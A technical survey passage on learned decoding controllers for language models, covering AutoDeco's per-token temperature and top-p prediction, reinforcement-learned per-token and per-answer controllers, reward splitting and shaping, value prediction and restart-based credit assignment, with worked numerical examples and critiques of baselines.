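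The researchers' four language models produced the training texts by rejection sampling, which means generating many solutions and keeping the successful ones. The problems came from DeepMath-103K, a collection of mathematics questions. At each position, AutoDeco rescales the model's probabilities with the predicted settings. The loss is the negative logarithm of the rescaled probability of the next token in the text.

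Temperature changes these probabilities smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust it. Top-p does not. A small change in p usually leaves the set of permitted tokens as it was, which gives a gradient of zero, and at certain values the set changes abruptly. During training, AutoDeco therefore replaces the cutoff with a gradual one. It sorts the tokens from most to least likely, adds up their probabilities, and multiplies each token's probability by

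m = exp(−30 · max(0, c − p))

where c is the running total up to and including that token. It then rescales the results to sum to one.

In the three-token example at temperature 1 with p = 0.9, the running totals are 0.665, 0.910 and 1. The smooth version's multipliers are 1, 0.74 and 0.05, which give final probabilities of 0.782, 0.213 and 0.005. Ordinary top-p gives 0.731, 0.269 and 0, because it keeps the token that crosses the threshold in full, while the smooth version reduces it. If the next token in the solution is C, raising p to 0.95 increases its probability under the smooth version from 0.005 to 0.022. This lowers the loss, so gradient descent raises p.

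Each token of a solution provides a gradient for the settings at that point, so training AutoDeco does not require working out which of hundreds of choices led to a final score. Training used about 400 steps and 6,000 solutions. A checker can help choose the solutions, but the loss includes no reward. Su and colleagues nevertheless group AutoDeco with methods that "typically rely on learned preferences or reward models", which is true of Latent Preference Optimization but not of AutoDeco. Zhou and colleagues more accurately describe AutoDeco as supervised fine-tuning.

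### Masking the easy tokens

At most positions, the model already gives the solution's token the highest probability. The loss there is lowest at a temperature near zero, so these tokens push the predicted temperature down everywhere. Wang and colleagues correct for this by ignoring a random share of these tokens, for example 60%.

This correction can have a large effect. Suppose that at some kind of position the model has two possible tokens and gives its first choice a probability of 80%, and that the first choice appears in 85% of the good solutions. The best-fitting temperature is then 0.80. After the program drops 60% of the easy cases, the first choice makes up only 69% of the rest, and the best-fitting temperature rises to 1.7. The researchers also found the opposite error, very high temperatures at uncertain tokens, and reduced it by giving more weight to tokens to which the model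 already gives a fairly high probability. What AutoDeco learns therefore depends partly on how its developers balance these two corrections.

### Results on four models

The next table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and on four general benchmarks covering science, broad knowledge, programming and following instructions. Default sampling uses a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1.

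| Model | Maths: greedy | Maths: default | Maths: AutoDeco | General: greedy | General: default | General: AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 46.4% | 49.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6% | 34.8% | 37.4% | 41.8% | 45.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 68.8% | 69.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 56.6% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 58.6% | 59.4% |

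AutoDeco had the highest average in every comparison, even on general tasks that were not in its training data. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on general tasks, the paper reports a gain of 4.4 points over default sampling, but the averages in its table, which match the individual scores, give a gain of only 1.6. The gains did not come with a loss of variety. With 64 attempts per mathematics problem, the same model solved 74.8% with AutoDeco and 70.9% with default sampling.

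Default sampling is a weak baseline, because a temperature of 1 with no truncation is more random than many developers would choose. Wang and colleagues also used the test questions to find the best fixed temperature for each benchmark, and then the best top-p. AutoDeco came within a point of this tuned setting in every case. A developer could probably get most of the benefit of tuning by using similar questions, although Wang and colleagues regard the tuned setting as out of reach in practice because nobody can tune on unseen questions.

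AutoDeco could change its settings at every token, but it only matched the tuned setting, which was the same for every question in a benchmark. This suggests that most of its gain comes from a better general level of randomness. Two other results also suggest this. In a version with some extra training, the average predicted temperature was 0.72 and the average top-p 0.79, both well below the default. On AIME, predicting only the temperature or only top-p gained 3 to 3.5 points, and predicting both gained about 3.5. The gains would overlap like this if each prediction mainly removed unlikely tokens.

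AutoDeco can still be useful for a system that receives many kinds of requests. The best fixed setting for Llama-Nemotron-8B was a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 on one mathematics competition, but 0.3 and 0.6 on a set of science questions. AutoDeco adjusts these settings without being told the task and adds only 1% to 2% to generation time. Wang and colleagues also released versions for three larger models, with up to several hundred billion parameters, but did not run the full set of benchmarks on them.

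### What fitting good solutions leaves out

A setting can make good solutions likely without being the setting that succeeds most often. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. At temperature 1, it chooses the first way 60% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. It chooses the second way 40% of the time and succeeds in 50% of those attempts. Its overall success rate is 74%.

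Seventy-three percent of the successful solutions begin in the first way. AutoDeco's loss, without its corrections, is lowest when the model reproduces this proportion, which happens at a temperature of about 0.41. The success rate then rises to 79%. Greedy decoding would always choose the first way and succeed 90% of the time. Fitting the successful solutions therefore moves the temperature in the right direction but leaves it well short of the best value. Repeating the cycle of writing, filtering and training would bring it closer, but each repetition would require new answers.

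The filtering also discards failed solutions. If the second way had appeared in no successful solution, there would be no way to tell whether it always fails or the model seldom uses it. The loss also ignores the number of attempts, so it would lead to the same settings whether a system writes one answer or writes eight and needs only one to be right.

AutoDeco also requires the probability of the next token to change smoothly with the setting. This is true of temperature, and of top-p after the change to its cutoff. It is not true of a choice between short answers and long reasoning, between two language models, or between two tools. One could still calculate how likely a known solution is under each option, but for reasoning modes this would mostly show which mode wrote the solution. A short solution is far more likely in the short mode, even for a problem on which that mode usually fails.

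## Choosing during generation and scoring before the end

AutoDeco changes its settings at every token, but it learns them from known solutions. A per-token controller can also learn by reinforcement learning, using one score for the finished answer to judge all its choices. Other methods don't change when settings are chosen, but give feedback before the answer is complete. Both approaches work on parts of an answer, but choosing more often changes what a controller can do, while earlier feedback is meant to make each choice easier to judge.

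### What a choice at every token gains and costs

A per-token controller can limit a setting to the parts of a generation where it helps. Suppose a low temperature solves a problem 72% of the time and a high one 70%. The small gap could be the net result of two larger, opposite effects. The high temperature might add 6 points while the model plans its solution and subtract 8 while it calculates. A controller that used the high temperature for planning and the low one for calculation would then succeed 78% of the time.

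Choosing the temperature separately at each token adds noise. Suppose temperature matters equally at all 500 tokens of an answer, so that picking the low temperature for one token raises the success rate by only 0.004 percentage points. If a controller's only parameter is the log-odds of the low temperature, its average gradient at even odds is 0.005, the same as for a per-answer choice. But REINFORCE adds up 500 random terms, one per token, and multiplies the sum by one advantage, which raises the standard deviation of the gradient estimate from 0.227 to about 5.1. The controller therefore needs about 500 times as many answers to estimate the gradient equally well. Five hundred independent draws almost always split close to half and half, so every answer gets nearly the same mixture of temperatures and none is a proper test of either one.

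The controller needs fewer answers if the update can ignore most tokens. If temperature matters at only five tokens and the update covers only those, the controller needs five times as many answers as a per-answer controller. Letting the controller keep its current setting, as Zhou and colleagues do, also reduces the number of random choices.

### A per-token controller for mathematics

Su and colleagues trained per-token controllers alongside the per-answer ones described earlier. Before each token, the controller picks a temperature of 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.25. Its input is the frozen language model's internal state, and one version also receives the number of tokens left before the length limit. The only reward is a checker's verdict on the final answer.

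Plain REINFORCE was too unstable to train this controller. Su and colleagues got it to work by removing training prompts whose rewards were extremely sparse or noisy, and by excluding from the update all tokens that already had a probability above 0.95 under the language model.

The drawback of leaving out near-certain tokens is that the controller gets no direct feedback about them, even though temperature still affects them. If a token has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, the model picks the alternative 2.5% of the time at temperature 1.25. Over 100 such tokens, the chance of picking the alternative at least once is 92%. The controller therefore has to apply what it learns from other tokens. It apparently did, because the trained controller made the model nearly deterministic more often where the model was already fairly certain.

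The table gives single-attempt accuracy on MATH. In the last column, some prompts also include an instruction to reason step by step.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 71.3% | 72.1% |
| Per-token controller | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Per-token controller given the remaining tokens | 80.8% | 82.3% |

The largest gain, 10.2 points, has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so chance cannot explain it. Per-answer control gained only one to two points on the same benchmark. With ordinary prompts, the per-answer controller solved 78.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts, and the better per-token controller solved a larger share in a single attempt.

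It is unclear how the controller achieves this. It gave most of its probability to the best fixed temperature, so the gain must come from occasionally choosing other temperatures. Su and colleagues looked for a simple rule behind these choices but did not find one. Answer lengths changed only moderately.

Uncertainty about the next token does not explain the gain on its own. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes EDT, one of the hand-written rules that set the temperature directly from the entropy of the next-token distribution. When Su and colleagues gave their controller only the entropy, it scored 72.0%, about the same as greedy decoding. The number of remaining tokens added about 3 points with ordinary prompts and about 4 with mixed ones. Because the length limit was fixed, this number is mainly a measure of how far into the answer the controller is.

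Another group needs to replicate such a large and unexplained improvement. Su and colleagues report per-token results only on MATH, and they test only models of at most 8 billion parameters. A useful test would keep the controller's mix of temperatures but shuffle them between positions. If accuracy fell back to that of greedy decoding, the improvement would be due to the timing of the choices.

### Why per-token control did worse elsewhere

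On a mixture of tasks, the per-answer controller trained with Latent Preference Optimization did better than the per-token one. Dhuliawala and colleagues explain this by saying that such tasks do not need fine control. That is plausible for this mixture, because a controller that mainly recognises the task needs only one choice per answer.

It does not explain their result on school mathematics alone. There the per-token controller also learned from known answers and finished about a point below greedy decoding. The difference may lie in the training. Latent Preference Optimization kept only the best and worst of a group of answers and credited or blamed the temperature choices throughout each one. Su and colleagues could not train on whole answers in this way until they had removed the near-certain tokens. The experiments also used different language models and problems of different difficulty,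 so noise is a plausible but unestablished explanation.

### A summarization controller scored by its own reward

Per-token control has also been tried on summarization, which has no exact checker. In *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for two small frozen models, Granite-3.3 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion. Before each token, the controller, a two-layer network, picks a temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and a top-p between 0.8 and 1.

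Each summary gets one score, which the researchers built by hand from five parts:

- overlap with a reference summary, measured by ROUGE-L (weight 0.5)
- closeness to an ideal length (weight 0.2)
- a bonus for using important words from the source (weight 0.1)
- a penalty if more than 30% of the words are repeats
- a penalty of 0.05 if the summary has no sentence-ending punctuation

Each training run used 100 prompts. The table shows the average score, and the last column gives the relative change in the controller's score between the first and last checks of a run.

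| Model and texts | Greedy | Temperature 0.3 | Controller | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, WikiHow | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.390 | +23% |
| Granite, arXiv | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 | −4% |
| Granite, BookSum | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.277 | +22% |
| Qwen, WikiHow | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.204 | −44% |
| Qwen, arXiv | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.226 | +54% |
| Qwen, BookSum | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.147 | +57% |

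The controller won every comparison, but it was trained on the same score used to judge it. A controller can raise that score by ending sentences properly or getting closer to the target length, even if the summary is no more accurate. When the researchers trained and tested on overlap alone, using Granite and arXiv papers, the controller scored 0.169 and the fixed temperature 0.170. With the length and repetition terms restored, the controller led 0.448 to 0.400. This suggests that it mostly improved the form of the summaries. Human ratings, or separate results for each part of the score, would help settle this.

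The fixed temperature was also a weak baseline. A temperature of 0.3 beat greedy decoding in all six cases, so a higher value might have done even better. If the network's outputs start near zero, an untrained controller picks temperatures around 0.7 and top-p values around 0.9. On WikiHow with Qwen, the score fell by 44% during training and the controller still came out ahead, so its advantage may come more from its starting point than from what it learned. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test a fixed temperature of 0.7.

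The training method, PPO, also gave early choices little direct feedback. PPO combines the observed reward with the predictions of a value network. With the constants used, the direct weight of the final score shrinks by about 6% per token, to only 0.2% for a choice made 100 tokens before the end. Feedback on early choices therefore came almost entirely from the value network, which had few prompts to learn from.

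### Spreading one score over an answer

Some methods divide the final score among the parts of the answer, so the language model receives rewards at many points instead of one. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the network's internal summary of the text. If the final score is 4 and a token has 10% of the attention, that token gets a reward of 0.4. The reward model's last layer already computes these weights when scoring the answer, so the method adds almost no computation.

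Attention weights are never negative, so a harmful phrase in a well-scored answer still gets a positive reward. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using Shapley values to divide the score among the answer's words, phrases or sentences. Each piece's share is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. Suppose phrase A alone scores 2, phrase B alone scores 1, and both together score 5. A adds 2 if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so its share is 3. B adds 1 or 3, so its share is 2.

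An exact calculation for N pieces needs 2ᴺ scores, so Cao and colleagues group the pieces and use an approximation whose computation grows with N². The reward model also has to score text with pieces missing. They acknowledge that a checker that evaluates only the final answer cannot do this.

Both methods improved language model training. Chan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews and matched the best score of ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. Cao and colleagues raised the average score for summaries from 1.60 to 4.35, and a language model judge preferred their summaries 61% of the time.

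Chan and colleagues found that even splitting the final reward equally among all tokens made training on long answers more stable, although an equal split adds no information about which tokens mattered. They attribute the benefit of their own method to less variable targets for PPO's value network. The evidence on equal splits is mixed. On a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter model, Chan and colleagues report average training scores of 6.44 with an equal split and 5.78 without. On a similar task, Cao and colleagues report test scores of 6.17 with an equal split and 6.93 without.

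### Why spreading the score cannot help an early choice

A controller that picks one setting before the first token gains nothing from such a division. Suppose token t receives the reward rₜ, and the rewards add up to the original score:

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = R(x, y)

The controller chose the setting before all of these rewards, so its return is their sum. Without discounting, the REINFORCE update is

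α · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T − b) · ∇ log π(s | x) = α · (R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(s | x)

The two updates are equal for every answer, so they are equally noisy. The setting receives 0.8 whether a program divides that score into 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 or gives it all at the end.

Discounting breaks the equality, but the controller would learn to prefer settings that produce short answers. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, the first choice is credited with 63% of a score spread evenly over 100 tokens, but only 20% of the same score spread over 500.

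Dividing the score does change the update for choices made later in the answer, because a token's return no longer includes rewards that came before it. It can also change which answer training favours. Suppose a model has written everything except the last word. One word leads to a score of 1 and receives 90% of the attention, while another leads to a score of 2 and receives 30%. If each token gets only its share, the first word's reward is 0.9 and the second's is 0.6, so training favours the worse answer. Chan and colleagues offer a proof that their method preserves the best policy, but the theorem they use requires each reward to depend only on the text so far, whereas attention shares depend on the finished answer. Keeping part of the score at the end, as both papers allow, reduces the risk.

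### Shaping and process rewards

The theorem concerns potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A developer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every partial answer, and each token earns an extra reward equal to the change in potential. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the effect on the total. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel:

new total = R(x, y) + Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt)

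If every finished answer has zero potential, shaping only subtracts Φ(prompt) from the return. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that every policy's return from a given starting point therefore changes by the same constant. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves the matching result for REINFORCE, that shaping without discounting acts as a baseline and leaves the average gradient unchanged.

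For a per-answer controller, this baseline depends only on the prompt. If the potential is the estimated chance of success and equals 0.71 for a prompt, the setting's reward is R − 0.71. This is a good baseline, but the controller could subtract it directly.

The length and repetition penalties that Bhardwaj and colleagues call "shaping" do not cancel, so they change the objective the controller optimizes.

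A process reward scores each step of a solution, usually with a learned model that judges whether the step is sound. One kind measures how much a step changes the chance of success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, estimate this change by generating several continuations from the points before and after a paragraph. This change can show which paragraph contains an error. Without discounting, though, the changes over the whole answer again add up to the final reward minus the chance of success at the start.

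Other process rewards do not add up to the final score, so they can contain information that the final score lacks. For example, they can penalise a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. But adding them up can favour settings that produce more steps, since ten steps scored 0.8 each total 8, while five steps scored 0.9 each total 4.5. The scores also come from a learned model, whose errors may differ between settings.

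### Judging an answer before it is finished

A controller can learn from less noisy rewards if it replaces the final score with a prediction made partway through. Let Vₖ be the chance that an answer ends up correct, given its first k tokens and its setting. With rewards of 0 and 1, the sampling noise under one setting splits into two parts:

Var(R | x, s) = Var(Vₖ) + E[Vₖ(1 − Vₖ)]

The last term is luck after token k, and an exact prediction removes it. Suppose promising openings succeed 90% of the time and other openings 30%. Setting A produces a promising opening 70% of the time and setting B two thirds of the time, which gives the earlier success rates of 72% and 70%. With exact predictions, the gap between these rates equals two standard errors at about 1,600 openings per setting, instead of 4,100 finished answers, and the program does not have to finish each answer.

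The prediction has to take the setting into account, because the setting also affects the rest of the answer. If only a fifth of the two-point gap arises in the opening and the predictor uses only the text, the measured gap shrinks to 0.4 points, and detecting it takes about 39,000 openings per setting. Errors that differ between the settings are worse, because writing more openings doesn't remove them. If predictions are two points too high under B and accurate under A, the measured gap disappears.

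A per-answer controller cannot avoid this bias by using the prediction as a baseline. *Le Critique* (2026) recommends full returns with value predictions as baselines, because a poor baseline adds noise but no bias. This works for the tokens that follow a partial answer, but a per-answer controller chooses its setting before the partial answer is generated. If the prediction Vₖ is exact, R − Vₖ averages zero for every setting, so subtracting Vₖ removes all the credit. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states the general condition that a baseline must be independent of the sampled response given the prompt, and it meets this condition by calculating the baseline from another, independent response.

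Value predictions are more useful for per-token choices. In the earlier example of a model writing a digit, a temperature of 1.5 made an error more likely than 0.6 did, but detecting the effect from final scores took about 1,200 answers per temperature. If the program could instead score each answer by its true chance of success just after the digit, about 60 answers per temperature would be enough, because later mistakes would no longer add noise to the comparison.

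A controller with good predictions might not have to rely on temperature alone. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) derives the best sampling distribution for a prompt under its assumptions, which combines a temperature with a tilt towards tokens whose continuations are more likely to pass the checker. The tilt can make the model's second choice of token more likely than its first, which temperature alone can't do because it never changes the ranking of tokens.

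### How good the predictions are

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) points out that when the reward is only right or wrong, the value of a partial answer is its probability of ending correctly. A small network can therefore learn this value as an ordinary yes-or-no prediction from the language model's internal state. Xu and colleagues trained a similar network and found that fewer than 1% of the state's components held most of the information needed for this prediction.

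They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. The AUC was moderate before the first token and mostly above 0.8 at the end of the answer. Much of this accuracy could come from telling easy prompts from hard ones. That ability is enough for a baseline, but a controller needs to compare settings on the same prompt, often to within a few points.

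Tests within a prompt are less encouraging. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested whether the value networks that PPO trains for mathematics could pick the best of five possible next steps from the same partial solution. They estimated each step's true value from 256 continuations. For most of training, a 7-billion-parameter model's value network did little better than chance, even though it explained 70% to 90% of the overall variance in returns. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resembled the training data and later ones did not.

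The problem persists in more recent work. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained networks of several sizes to predict from a fixed 8-billion-parameter model's partial answers whether it would succeed. At every size, the results varied sharply with the random seed.

VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the value network with new samples. It samples nine continuations from each step and uses the share that succeed to estimate that step's value. On mathematics problems, it reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and in two thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one. Nine samples give a standard error of up to 17 percentage points, but 70% to 90% of the estimates were within 5 points of the true value. Most partial solutions must therefore have been almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

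When a setting is chosen once per answer, sampling extra continuations from the same opening is a poor use of computation. In the example with promising and unpromising openings, one answer under setting A has a variance of 0.202. The average of nine continuations from one opening still has a variance of 0.090, because all nine depend on whether that opening was promising. The average of nine separate answers has a variance of 0.022. Continuations save only the computation needed to generate the opening again.

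### Restarting under different settings

A program can also restart from a shared opening and continue it under each setting, so that the luck of the opening cancels out. About 2,500 pairs of continuations would then be enough, instead of 4,100 pairs of separate answers, given the same two kinds of opening and a two-point gap that arises entirely after the restart. The comparison measures only what the settings do after the restart, so it suits a controller that chooses again at each step better than one that chooses once.

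No study appears to have trained a decoding controller this way. In the closest experiment, described earlier, Lin and colleagues replaced short passages of high-temperature answers with low-temperature text and let the model continue.

Where a restart begins can matter when restarts are used to train language models. Samanta and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model on 400 olympiad problems, with four ordinary answers and four restarted ones per prompt. Restarting at a random step did about as well as GRPO. Restarting where the model located its own first error gave the best result on seven of ten benchmarks for the larger model and six of ten for the smaller one. On programming problems, this method reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster.

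It is less certain that better credit for individual steps caused these gains. The larger model solved 26.0% of olympiad problems before training and 25.5% afterwards, so all its gains came on other kinds of questions. The programming results support the explanation more directly. A stronger model classified about half the restarts as coming before the real error. Those restarts led to a correct program within four attempts 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the rest.

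Samanta and colleagues restart only from failures, which makes sense for correcting mistakes. A controller would also need restarts from successful answers, because comparing settings only after failures would overrepresent situations in which the model has already gone wrong. A high temperature may look better in those situations than it is overall.

A restart can measure the full effect of a per-answer choice if the two settings share random numbers, as in the comparisons described earlier. Both settings then produce the same opening, so the program can generate it once and continue separately under each setting from the first token that differs. On average, the difference in reward between the two branches is exactly the difference in the settings' expected rewards. Generating several continuations of each branch reduces the noise from after the split.
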